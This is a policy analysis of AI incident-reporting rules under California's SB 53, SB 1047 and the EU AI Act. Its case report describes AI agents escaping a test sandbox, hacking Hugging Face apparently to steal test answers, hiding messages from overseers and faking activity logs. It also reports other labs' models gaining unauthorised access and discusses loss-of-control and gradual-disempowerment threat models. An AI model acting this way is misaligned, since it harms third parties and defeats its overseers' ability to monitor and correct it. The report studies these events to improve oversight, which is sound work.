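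The ricin case shows a drawback of asking about causation first. Expert help with a biological or chemical weapon is on the short list, but investigators of a foiled plot may need weeks to find out whether a chatbot provided such help, and by then the assessor has closed the file.

Two of the escalations, for the deepfakes and the psychological harm, also depended on judgement beyond the written scale. Both harms scored 3 in several categories but did not reach level 4 in any, and the framework has no rule for combining categories. Gomez and colleagues escalated them because they grouped the individual cases and judged the whole group severe. That seems right, but another assessor who followed the scale literally could have stopped at an alert.

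The test covered only ten cases, and the same team wrote and applied the criteria. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that other assessors might decide differently and recommend exercises with a wider group. They also chose well-known incidents, so the test provides little evidence about over-inclusion. A company handles thousands of minor faults a year, and nobody has yet run those through the eight steps to count the false alarms.

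### Waiting for confirmed harm

Gomez and colleagues trace under-detection to four patterns in how laws define incidents. The most familiar is to wait until somebody is hurt, which leaves out a theft of weights with no known victim. A developer whose model has helped a user with a nerve agent may likewise never learn what happened next. (Their paper quotes SB 53's wider whistleblower definition, so the gap in the reporting duty is larger than they describe.)

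The International Health Regulations, which set out how countries report outbreaks to the World Health Organization, require governments to report even a single case of smallpox, SARS or a new type of influenza in humans. Gomez and colleagues propose a similar "always notify" list for AI, made up of help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of a model's weights, and the developer's loss of control. They would reserve it for cases where there is little time to act, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single party can observe both the danger and its result.

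The list works better for some entries than others. A laboratory can confirm smallpox, and a company can usually confirm that somebody copied a file. Nobody has an equivalent test for loss of control. A rule on weapons would have to say how much help from a chatbot counts, since chemistry students also ask about toxins.

### Judging each case alone

From late December 2025, users of the social network X asked xAI's chatbot Grok to undress people in photographs. Deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour over 24 hours in early January, according to The Star's *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026). The five other leading sites for such images averaged 79 an hour. Gomez and colleagues credit Oh's figure to the research group AI Forensics and call all the images non-consensual, which her count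 does not establish. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) instead reported that, in a sample of more than 20,000 Grok images, 53% showed people in minimal attire and 2% appeared to show people aged 18 or under.

Oh's rate comes to about 160,000 images a day. An assessor who rated each image separately might give it a severity of 2 or 3, and none would be escalated. Victims did complain, but in separate reports about separate pictures. One student told Bloomberg, in a story carried by The Star, that she and her friends had reported altered pictures of her to X and never received a response.

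SB 53 would not require xAI to report any of this, because nobody died or suffered a physical injury. DORA, by contrast, requires banks to add up incidents with a common cause. Gomez and colleagues propose doing the same for AI incidents that share a technical fault, a model capability or a context, with a different time window for each.

Counting incidents is harder for AI than for bank outages. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists as unresolved whether a recurring failure is one incident or many, and how to count harm that one model spreads across many people or deployments. Grouping cases also requires someone to have information on all of them. Intelligence agencies, journalists and auditors uncovered the Russian campaigns, and Gomez and colleagues conclude that even pooled data from every AI developer would not have exposed them.

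### Wording that nobody can test

The EU's item on breaches of fundamental-rights obligations might well cover Grok's images. But an engineer monitoring a model's output cannot directly check whether such a breach has happened. Somebody would first have to list the obligations, decide what would breach each one, and find signs of a breach in the company's data. "Serious harm" to health has the same problem, since a developer has no scale for seriousness and no medical records.

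California has the opposite problem. Its casualty and damage thresholds are easy to apply, but they leave out moderate harms. Gomez and colleagues give the example of a cyber breach that causes documented psychological harm among 10,000 users. They prefer DORA's approach, which uses several modest numerical tests that a firm can check in its own records.

### Continuing harm without an incident

The last pattern concerns standing conditions. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that in a given week 0.07% of ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, according to Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis*, so these shares come to about 560,000, 1.2 million and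 1.2 million people. The groups overlap, so the figures can't be added together. Gomez and colleagues give a combined figure of about 500,000 for psychosis, mania and suicidal thoughts, which leaves out the estimate of 1.2 million for suicidal planning or intent.

None of this shows how much harm ChatGPT caused. Many of these people would have been ill anyway, and some may have received useful advice. Some clinical evidence suggests that chatbots can make matters worse. Dolan (2026), in *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real*, reports that 61% of such cases at one large medical centre involved patients in their first episode of psychosis. This complicates another proposal by Gomez and colleagues, to score an incident as more severe when the victim is vulnerable, because people in a first episode usually have no diagnosis that a company could have on file.

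A rule that requires a distinct event would never apply to such harm, but a rule that applies whenever the harm is present would apply every week indefinitely, and officials would soon stop reading the reports. Individual deaths are an exception because each can be reportable in the EU, but a regulator who received ten such reports would still not know whether the problem was growing.

### A rise in the rate as the trigger

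Gomez and colleagues propose treating a change in the amount of harm as the event, an approach they call tolerance-based monitoring. It comes from finance, where firms compare fraud losses with a normal level and raise an alarm when losses exceed a set tolerance. An AI company would report a sudden jump above its baseline, a sustained increase over a set period, or the crossing of a fixed threshold. For example, if the share of ChatGPT users with signs of psychosis or mania rose from 0.07% to 0.08%, that would be a datable increase of 80,000 people a week.

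This requires common definitions first, then continuous measurement, then tolerances. So far, companies have published occasional studies using their own categories. Anthropic, for instance, has measured the "disempowerment potential" of conversations, which only partly overlaps with OpenAI's categories.

Small changes in measurement can also look like changes in harm. Suppose that 0.07% of users are in crisis, and that a company's software detects 80% of them but wrongly flags 0.05% of everyone else. It will flag about 0.106% of users, nearly half of them by mistake. If an update raises the false alarm rate to 0.07%, the flagged share rises by about a fifth although nobody's health has changed. OpenAI warns that its future figures may not be comparable with past ones for reasons like this. A company could also hide a real rise by changing its method, as Silicon Valley Bank did with its stress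 tests.

The choice of baseline matters as much. A rule that reports only changes above a set tolerance misses any harm that already exists on the first day. If the baseline is always last year's figure and the tolerance is 10%, a harm that grows by 9% every year never triggers a report, although it doubles in about eight years. A fixed baseline or an absolute ceiling would prevent this, but someone would then have to decide how many people in crisis are acceptable.

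Outsiders can sometimes do the monitoring. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that the share of Grok's images on X showing people in minimal attire fell from about half to below 10% by mid-January, after X added safeguards. Grok's own website and app could still produce far more explicit pictures. Outsiders cannot monitor private conversations, and the company that holds them may not keep up with reviewing them. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not get through the disturbing messages it had to review.

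Tolerance-based monitoring therefore needs both kinds of trigger. A rise above the tolerated level is an event, but only a company that measures continuously will know about it, so the law has to use a lasting feature of companies to decide which ones must measure. The number of users is the obvious choice because a lasting condition does its damage by affecting many people, while training compute would be a poor choice.

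### Adverse event reports in medicine

Drug regulators have decades of experience with event reports. More than 100 Americans died in 1937 after taking Elixir Sulfanilamide, a medicine that nobody had tested for safety. Congress passed a drug safety law the next year, and in 1962 it required companies to tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about adverse reactions. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues recommend a similar system for AI. Developers would have to report certain severe events, and anyone could volunteer reports of lesser ones. Like Bommasani and colleagues, Gailmard's group wants the mandatory part to start narrow.

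Most adverse drug reactions are never reported to the regulator. Hazell and Shakir's review of 37 studies, summarised in *Mining Patients' Narratives in Social Media for Pharmacovigilance*, found a median under-reporting rate of 94%, and 95% for serious reactions. Even unmistakable reactions go unreported, such as toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction. Canada had 674 episodes of it over six years, and the country's monitoring programme received reports of 4% of them, according to *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*.

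For *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) traced known cases of harm to Medicare patients back through hospital records. Hospitals had missed half of the cases, down from the 86% that TechTarget gives for the equivalent 2012 report. Staff often had not recorded a case because their hospital defined harm narrowly. A companion memo, *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, found that hospitals reported only five of 15 events that they had recorded and had a duty to report to outside authorities.

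Reports about medical AI have been less informative still. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) found 943 US reports between 2010 and 2023 for 823 AI devices, and more than 98% of the reports concerned fewer than five devices. None gave the location of the event, and 73% did not say whether a health professional had reported it. The form's categories are malfunction, injury and death, and none of them fits well when a diagnostic model slowly becomes less accurate as the mix of patients changes.

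The closest parallel to harm from chatbots is the painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx). More than 80 million people took it between 1999 and 2004, when its maker withdrew it because a trial had shown that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Heart attacks are common in the older people who took it, so a doctor who saw one had little reason to blame a painkiller. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026) notes that voluntary reports are consistently poor at detecting common illnesses. The study compared British patients' use of the drug just before a heart attack, stroke or heart failure with the same patients' earlier use, and the danger showed up within two years of the drug's launch.

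In *The Tell-Tale Heart*, Brownstein, Sordo and colleagues (2007) worked out when a tolerance on heart-attack admissions at two Boston hospitals would have raised an alarm about rofecoxib. Their baseline was the monthly average for 1997 and 1998, 47.1 admissions per 100,000. They added each month's deviation from the baseline to a running total, so that several slightly bad months could raise the alarm as well as one very bad month. They set the alarm level to give one false alarm every 50 months on average. The total first crossed that level in January 2000, eight months after rofecoxib's launch and more than four years before its withdrawal. From November 2000 it stayed above the alarm level for 48 months, until the month after the withdrawal.

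The researchers knew in hindsight which illness to look at. A regulator who followed 100 illnesses with the same setting would get about two false alarms a month. The data came from one city, and another drug of the same type was on sale for most of the period. Even so, the method found a harm that single reports were very unlikely to reveal.

An AI version of the British study would be harder to run, because that study used records that held both the prescription and the illness. Chatbot companies know who talked to the model and for how long, but hospitals know who became ill. Gomez and colleagues observe that developers, who can see most hazards first, also have the least reason to report them. The problem is worse for near misses. Sidhu and colleagues find no widely adopted system for recording them in AI, whereas aviation and other high-risk industries collect them routinely.

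### Harm that builds up slowly

Some researchers think the gravest risk from AI could be gradual. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, with an "accumulative" one. In the accumulative version, manipulation, insecure computer systems, surveillance and economic disruption reinforce one another and weaken society until it collapses from a shock it would once have survived.

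*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes a harm that needs no final shock. They argue that governments and companies serve people partly because they depend on them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI takes over those roles, that dependence weakens, and people lose influence even though elections and markets continue. Each step can be sensible for whoever takes it, since a firm that keeps expensive staff may lose out to one that does not. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) includes this process among the pathways to loss of control, along with a model that rapidly copies itself out of a laboratory. California's loss-of-control category would not cover gradual disempowerment unless somebody was hurt.

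One reply is that societies notice slow harm and correct it, as they did with much industrial pollution. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that the correction depended on the leverage of voters and workers, which they expect to decline. Another reply is that loyal and capable AI advisers could help people see the danger and protect their interests. That helps individuals, but it does not remove the competitive pressure on a firm or a state to rely on AI. The hardest objection to answer is that many technologies have caused accumulating harms without a collapse, and neither paper establishes how much erosion would be too much. Without some idea of the breaking point, a regulator has no principled way to set a tolerance.

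Researchers have begun to measure a small part of the process. Anthropic's study of 1.5 million Claude conversations, which Gomez and colleagues cite, found severe disempowerment potential in fewer than one in 1,000, and that share rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud worked on both this study and *Gradual Disempowerment*. But the study covers individual users' conversations with a chatbot, so it doesn't measure whether a government needs its citizens less than before.

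Event triggers would probably miss both versions. Kasirzadeh's version would include many incidents, but each would go to a different office under a different law, and the last would come too late. In Kulveit and colleagues' version, the steps are mostly lawful business decisions that nobody has a reason to report.

A structure trigger would at least cover the companies whose models do the work, but the harms they would have to look for depend on the duty. The state acts' duties for large developers concern catastrophes that come from a single incident, so even a thorough assessment under them could leave out gradual harm entirely. The yearly assessment under the EU's Digital Services Act comes closer because it covers elections.

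No company can measure the whole process, however, because it consists of what thousands of firms and public bodies do together. The relevant figures are national ones, such as the share of tax revenue that comes from wages. A legislature could set a tolerance for such a figure and require ministers to respond when the figure moves outside it. That duty would fall on the government, not on any developer, and none of the AI laws described so far contains such a duty.

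## Case report: the July 2026 OpenAI agents incident

The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 had dates, a victim and a known culprit, so unlike a slow loss of human influence, it should have been an easy case for an event trigger. It was also the first real test of the state incident laws. Only California's was in force, and state officials concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the break-in.

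OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack when agents running on those models left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, apparently to find the answers to the test. Nobody had told them to leave the environment or attack a real company. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July and blamed an autonomous AI agent. On 21 July, OpenAI said the agents were its own. Some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public, and others on a stronger prototype. OpenAI (2026) later described the prototype as an internal research model that it had never intended to release.

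### Applying the category that needs no harm

Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require harm, and no death or injury is publicly known. Loss of control is one of those three, so it does not apply, although the agents plainly escaped control. The fourth is deception of the developer. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) tested the incident against this category in July, when the public knew little, and found it unclear whether OpenAI had to report. Evidence from August strengthens the case for reporting.

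The category covers only models above the 10^26 FLOP threshold. Arnold and Llerena assume that both models qualify. OpenAI is almost certainly a frontier developer because of its earlier models, but its disclosure did not give the training compute for these two, and a strong model can now fall below the threshold. If only the prototype exceeded the threshold, only its agents could make the incident reportable.

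Arnold and Llerena found it hard to say whether the agents had used deception. The agents had bypassed their restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen answers, which looks deceptive. But they might simply have used every available means, and in July outsiders did not know whether they had tried to hide what they did. In late August METR and another research group, Redwood Research, published the results of an outside review. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, METR reported that the agents left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. Faking a log is deception on almost any definition, and people can recognise it without a theory of what the agent intends.

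The model must also deceive the developer, with the aim of subverting the developer's controls or monitoring. Tricking Hugging Face would not count. False log entries probably would count, if OpenAI's staff used those logs to see what the agents were doing. The escape alone might not count, because a model can get past a barrier without deceiving anyone.

Commentators disagree about the exclusion for evaluations. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported in July that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, and the wording supports them. The exclusion covers only an evaluation designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning deception of the developer, whereas OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking on set tasks in a closed environment. KQED's reading would also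 let a developer exempt almost any accident with an unreleased model, since so much of what happens to such a model is testing.

The last element is the hardest to satisfy, because "materially increased catastrophic risk" refers to disasters with more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Arnold and Llerena note that the break-in caused limited financial loss and no physical injury, far less than the disasters in the definition. They add that most improvements in capability raise the potential for harm somewhat.

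OpenAI's own description suggests that the incident did demonstrate increased risk. OpenAI called the break-in "an unprecedented cyber incident" and concluded that hacking abilities measured in tests carry over to real systems. Whether the risk increased depends largely on the baseline, which the act does not specify. The agents were no more dangerous on the day of the attack than on the day before, but they were more dangerous than OpenAI had believed when it chose its safeguards. The incident therefore demonstrated increased risk if the baseline is OpenAI's earlier estimate.

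OpenAI could still defend a decision not to report, though less easily after METR's findings than in July. Arnold and Llerena object more broadly to the design of the category. The duty to report begins only once somebody knows whether the agents were deceptive and whether the danger rose, yet the purpose of a report is to help officials find out.

The break-in was arguably also reportable under the catastrophic harm category, whose definition lists a cyberattack by a model acting without meaningful human oversight. That fairly describes what happened. On the broad reading of the category, the cost of Hugging Face's clean-up would be enough, but on the narrow reading the loss would have to exceed $1 billion.

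### The state's answer

On 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a state Assembly hearing that the event "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The office later told Mission Local that the legislature had not meant the law to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. That is true, but it does not answer the criticism. The company's own models attacked a firm that had no part in the test, which is different from an ordinary incident such as a hack of the company's payroll system.

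Snow testified before METR and Redwood published their findings, so he could not have considered the faked logs. The office's later statement, as Mission Local reports it, does not mention the deception category. The background paper for the hearing, California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), also omits it. The paper describes the duty as covering incidents that result in death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage, so legislators who relied on it would have thought the question was simpler than it is. Only the Attorney General can sue over a missing report, and a court would then interpret the definition for itself, so the office's view is not final.

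If the category did apply, the next dispute would be over when OpenAI discovered the incident, because California's 15 days run from discovery. OpenAI wrote on 21 July that its security team had discovered the activity internally. The Attorney General's later complaint attributes a different account to the company, in which it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack days afterwards. Mission Local reports that OpenAI had acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. OpenAI went public well within the period if discovery came in mid-July, but the deadline had passed weeks before the attack if detecting the irregular activity in May counted as discovery.

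A report to the state would have added little in this case. OpenAI's public blog post contained more than California's form requires, and a report would have been confidential. But OpenAI published the post after the victim had gone public. If the agents had broken into a company that did not notice, OpenAI could have kept quiet without clearly breaking the law.

Voluntary disclosure also left gaps. Arnold and Llerena list questions left open by the July posts, including how hard the test environment was to escape, what pressures in the task led to the behaviour, how long the breach went undetected, and whether earlier incidents should have warned the company. METR and Redwood could not fill all of these gaps because their review covered only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July and, at OpenAI's request, they agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated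 and fixed the problem.

### Whether EU law required a report

OpenAI's position in Europe looks weaker. Article 55 of the AI Act already required providers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents. The break-in fits the Act's list of harms only if it caused serious harm to property or breached a duty that protects fundamental rights, such as data protection. But the Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, also covers serious cybersecurity breaches, and a break-in by the provider's own models seems to fit that description at least as well as a theft from the provider.

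The Act exempts testing on a model before it reaches the market, and OpenAI could use this exemption for the prototype. The exemption does not obviously cover GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public. OpenAI might reply that it tested a version customers never had, with refusals reduced for the evaluation. This reply is weak because it would let a provider avoid the reporting rules for any released model by switching off its safeguards, even though switching them off makes an accident more likely.

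Herbosch regards the incident as reportable in Europe and has the better argument on the actual facts. If every agent had run on the prototype, whether the incident was reportable would be much less certain, because the Act's preamble and text conflict on accidents during development. The law would then be least clear about the prototype, the more capable of the two models.

Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who led its work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reports that he also urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively. His complaint does not settle whether OpenAI broke the law. The company may have believed that it owed no report, and a member of Parliament does not automatically see what providers send to the AI Office. The Office was also in a poor position to insist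 on a report in July, because its powers to demand documents, inspect models and impose fines began on 2 August, 12 days after OpenAI's disclosure.

### Would SB 1047 have covered it?

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 53 and SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024. He told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the incident because it could be triggered in several ways. Wiener was running for Congress at the time and had an interest in being right, so his claim needs checking against the bill.

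SB 1047 would have required developers to report any "artificial intelligence safety incident" to the Attorney General within 72 hours. It defined this as an incident that demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm in one of four ways. Two of them fit the Hugging Face break-in well: a model autonomously behaving in a way its user had not requested, and a critical failure of technical or administrative controls. Neither requires deception or injury, and the definition has no exclusion for evaluations, so most of the arguments about SB 53 would not have arisen under SB 1047.

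Under SB 1047, OpenAI could still have argued, much as under SB 53, that a limited break-in at one company did not demonstrably make critical harm more likely. The bill defined critical harm as mass casualties, at least $500 million in damage from certain causes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or harm of similar gravity. The argument would have been harder to make than under SB 53, because SB 1047 did not require the increase in risk to be material and its damage threshold was half as large. The models would also have had to meet the bill's compute and cost thresholds. Wiener is probably right that the bill would have covered the incident.

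Some critics of the veto make the stronger claim that SB 1047 could have helped prevent the attack. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that the state could have started setting up mandatory audits and requiring companies to prevent such incidents. A former OpenAI employee estimated that the bill would have sped up state AI policy by about two years.

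The bill's best-known safeguard, a "kill switch" for shutting down a model completely, would not have helped much, because a company can only switch off agents that it knows have escaped. An outside auditor might have noticed poor monitoring. The bill also required developers to assess whether a model could cause critical harm before they used it, but this duty did not apply to training or reasonable evaluation, and OpenAI was running an evaluation.

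Newsom's spokesperson replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two of the members of Congress who had urged Newsom to veto SB 1047, said they did not regret doing so, and Khanna still thinks regulation should be federal. Newsom had objected in 2024 that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models. The July incident does not support that objection, because it involved advanced models from one of the largest developers. SB 53 missed the incident because of how the law defines one, and a lower compute threshold would not have changed that.

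### Similar incidents and OpenAI's request

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed its own hacking tests. On 30 July it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models reached the open internet through a misconfigured test environment and gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. Meta disclosed unauthorised access by its own models soon after. Reuters later tied OpenAI to an undisclosed incident in May, in which agents hijacked a German website. According to Mission Local, SB 53 covered none of these incidents.

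On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive called for a law requiring companies to disclose hacks by their agents. On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports. OpenAI wants developers to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for potential serious incidents, which it defines as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. It also wants stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development.

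SB 53's incident categories already apply to unreleased models, so extending the law to models in training would change less than it seems to. The monitoring duty would be a real change, because a duty to report begins only when a company discovers an incident, which gives it little reason to look. Anthropic found its three incidents only because it looked. Like the proposal to monitor harm against a tolerance, OpenAI's request uses a structure trigger to determine who must monitor and an event trigger to determine which events matter.

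OpenAI's definition would have covered the Hugging Face break-in without proof of injury, but it is narrow and might not cover an agent that hijacks a website without reading anything confidential. Arnold and Llerena would go further and require reports of events that are unexpected, that point to advanced abilities in fields such as hacking and biology, or that reveal a failure of safety or security. Because they accept that such a broad category calls for a lighter duty, they would allow periodic reports on less urgent events and let companies combine and anonymise some of them. They would also give an agency power to refine the rules and investigate. Their proposal suits AI better because nobody can describe its next failure in advance, but companies would find it harder to apply than a rule about confidential information.

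OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, and some observers doubt its motives. Darren Kimura, the head of an AI control company, said that constant monitoring would cost smaller competitors more than they could easily absorb, which would protect companies like OpenAI, but that the protections might be necessary (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). OpenAI says that its new safeguards have required substantial engineering work and delayed research. Applying the monitoring duty only above SB 53's revenue line would spare start-ups the cost, but it would also exempt any start-up whose agents were capable of the same attack.

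### The attorney general's investigation

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, could act without a reportable incident. His office announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Pennsylvania's attorney general joined a coalition of 15 states demanding transparency from the company, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

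The investigation soon produced information that had not appeared in any incident report. OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI's agents attacked or gained unauthorised access to foreign government databases of health information, and that swarms of them obtained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. The alleged internal attack would fall outside OpenAI's proposed definition, because the company was the only victim. In late July, OpenAI had said it had found no other activity as severe or as large as the Hugging Face intrusion.

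The figure of 80 needs some care because it comes from OpenAI's opponent in a lawsuit, and a loss of control could be anything from an agent reaching a forbidden web page to a break-in like the one at Hugging Face. Bonta says he cannot tell how serious the incidents were because OpenAI will not provide detailed information about all the ones it knows of. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes his complaint that the company answered subpoenas with public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

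*California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Bonta sued on 16 November. OpenAI said that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" and that it concerns a problem faced by "every major AI lab", according to *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026). If OpenAI is right, its complaint about the lawsuit may be fair, but a problem shared by every major lab is also a good argument for a reporting law that covers them all.

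The laws named at the head of the complaint cover unfair competition and nuisance, and neither depends on SB 53's definition of an incident. Broad, old laws therefore reached conduct that the new reporting categories had apparently missed, though they did so four months after the break-in and while the company was contesting what it had to hand over.

Other duties in SB 53 might matter here because they applied to OpenAI, as a large frontier developer, before anything went wrong. OpenAI had to follow its published safety framework and send the state summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Bonta alleges that OpenAI did not comply with its internal policies. If those policies were part of the published framework, each violation could bring a penalty of up to $1 million. The summaries are confidential, so the public cannot know whether they contained any warning.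 Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, told the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

### Newsom's order

In early September Newsom signed a law that sets up a system for certifying independent organisations to review AI models for safety risks. On 18 September he issued the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). Its preamble cites AI agents that had worked, sometimes collectively, to defeat AI companies' security protocols. According to Kuang's *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (2026), the order directs state agencies to draft new safety rules and revives parts of SB 1047, including the kill switch.

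The agencies' recommendations came out on 18 November, when the state announced its next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). KQED's *Newsom Plans Executive Order to Fast-Track AI Safety Laws* reports that the administration's report ran to 85 pages and that in December Newsom was planning another order, which would let agencies prepare for AI safety bills before the legislature passed them. An executive order can speed up that work, but only a new statute can change what counts as a critical safety incident. The Department of Technology's yearly recommendations concern which models and developers the law covers, so they would not fix the incident definition either.

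### How much one case can show

This one case shows that California's definition can miss a serious event. State officials knew what had happened, the victim was publicly known and the company had admitted responsibility, yet the officials found no duty to report. The definition may have missed the event because the event did not cause the required harm, or because officials overlooked the deception category. The public record does not show which. New wording would fix the first problem, but the second would also require better guidance.

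The case cannot show how often such events happen, because outsiders know only about incidents that a victim noticed, a company chose to disclose or a journalist uncovered. KQED pointed out in July that silence from other developers did not mean they had had no incidents, and Meta disclosed one soon afterward. Comparing companies by the number of incidents they disclose would also be unfair to those that looked hardest for them.

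It also cannot show how many trivial reports a wider definition would bring, though OpenAI's 80 losses of control give a rough first idea. Eighty short reports would be a small burden for OpenAI and for the office that received them, even if most were minor. But the number could rise quickly as companies give agents more work, and a rule that covered every failed attempt to leave a test environment could produce thousands.

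The incident was also an easy case for structure triggers, since OpenAI exceeds any sensible threshold for size or spending. If the agents had belonged to a small company that had never trained a model above 10^26 FLOP, SB 53 would not have applied to it, and better wording in the incident categories would not have helped.

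## Enforcement record: information requests and lawsuits

Regulators and courts have used both kinds of trigger against AI companies. In Europe, the AI Office has been able since August 2026 to demand answers from any company that offers a general-purpose model, without having to show that anyone was harmed. In the United States, bereaved families have been suing chatbot companies since 2024.

### What the AI Office can demand

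The Office's powers over model providers began on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties they enforce took effect. The Commission can demand documents and information (Article 91), evaluate a model and require access to it (Article 92), call for corrective measures (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101).

These powers escalate roughly in steps. The Commission can evaluate a model to investigate systemic risk, or to judge compliance when the information it has is insufficient. It can ask a provider to reduce a risk once an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. As a last resort, it can ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

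Refusing an information request is enough to get a company fined, as Stan (2026) notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. If a company doesn't answer a request, the Commission must send a second one before it can impose a fine, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. A regulation that took effect on 10 August, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, also lets a company facing a fine see the file and reply in writing to the Commission's preliminary findings.

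The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical talks with providers as the AI Office's "first tool of choice", with formal powers for cases where talks are not enough. The Office has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other firms' models, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Whistleblowers could be especially useful, since the Office otherwise depends heavily on what providers choose to tell it.

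Few people do this work. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president for technology, told a member of the European Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). In late July, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the evaluation unit at 36 people. By comparison, the Federal Reserve had about 20 people on Silicon Valley Bank alone once the bank joined the large-bank group.

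National authorities are further behind. 高 reports that by March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission their single point of contact, a step due in August 2025. Reports of serious incidents with high-risk systems will go to national authorities, so this delay could matter once those rules apply.

### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests, titled "Simple request for information", on 24 August, and providers of systemic-risk models got extra questions about their duties under Article 55 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The requests went to more than 30 recipients in the US, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). The Commission confirmed the number on 1 September but did not name the recipients (The Star, 2026, *EU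 questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*).

The figure of 30 makes the safety inquiry look broader than it was. Euractiv reported that the Commission asked more than 30 companies about copyright, but put its safety questions to some developers of the most advanced models. Virkkunen said some providers got no safety questions because the Commission had already been in close contact with them.

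The safety questions covered how companies stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, how they handle outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. The AI Office could therefore ask about security before any theft, whereas California's incident categories don't cover thefts that hurt nobody.

The summer's break-ins soon became part of the inquiry. On 9 October the Act's scientific panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents, according to the European Commission. On 12 October, Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) reported that Virkkunen had confirmed the Commission had sent binding requests to OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms. Both American companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office judged the documents insufficient,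 according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026).

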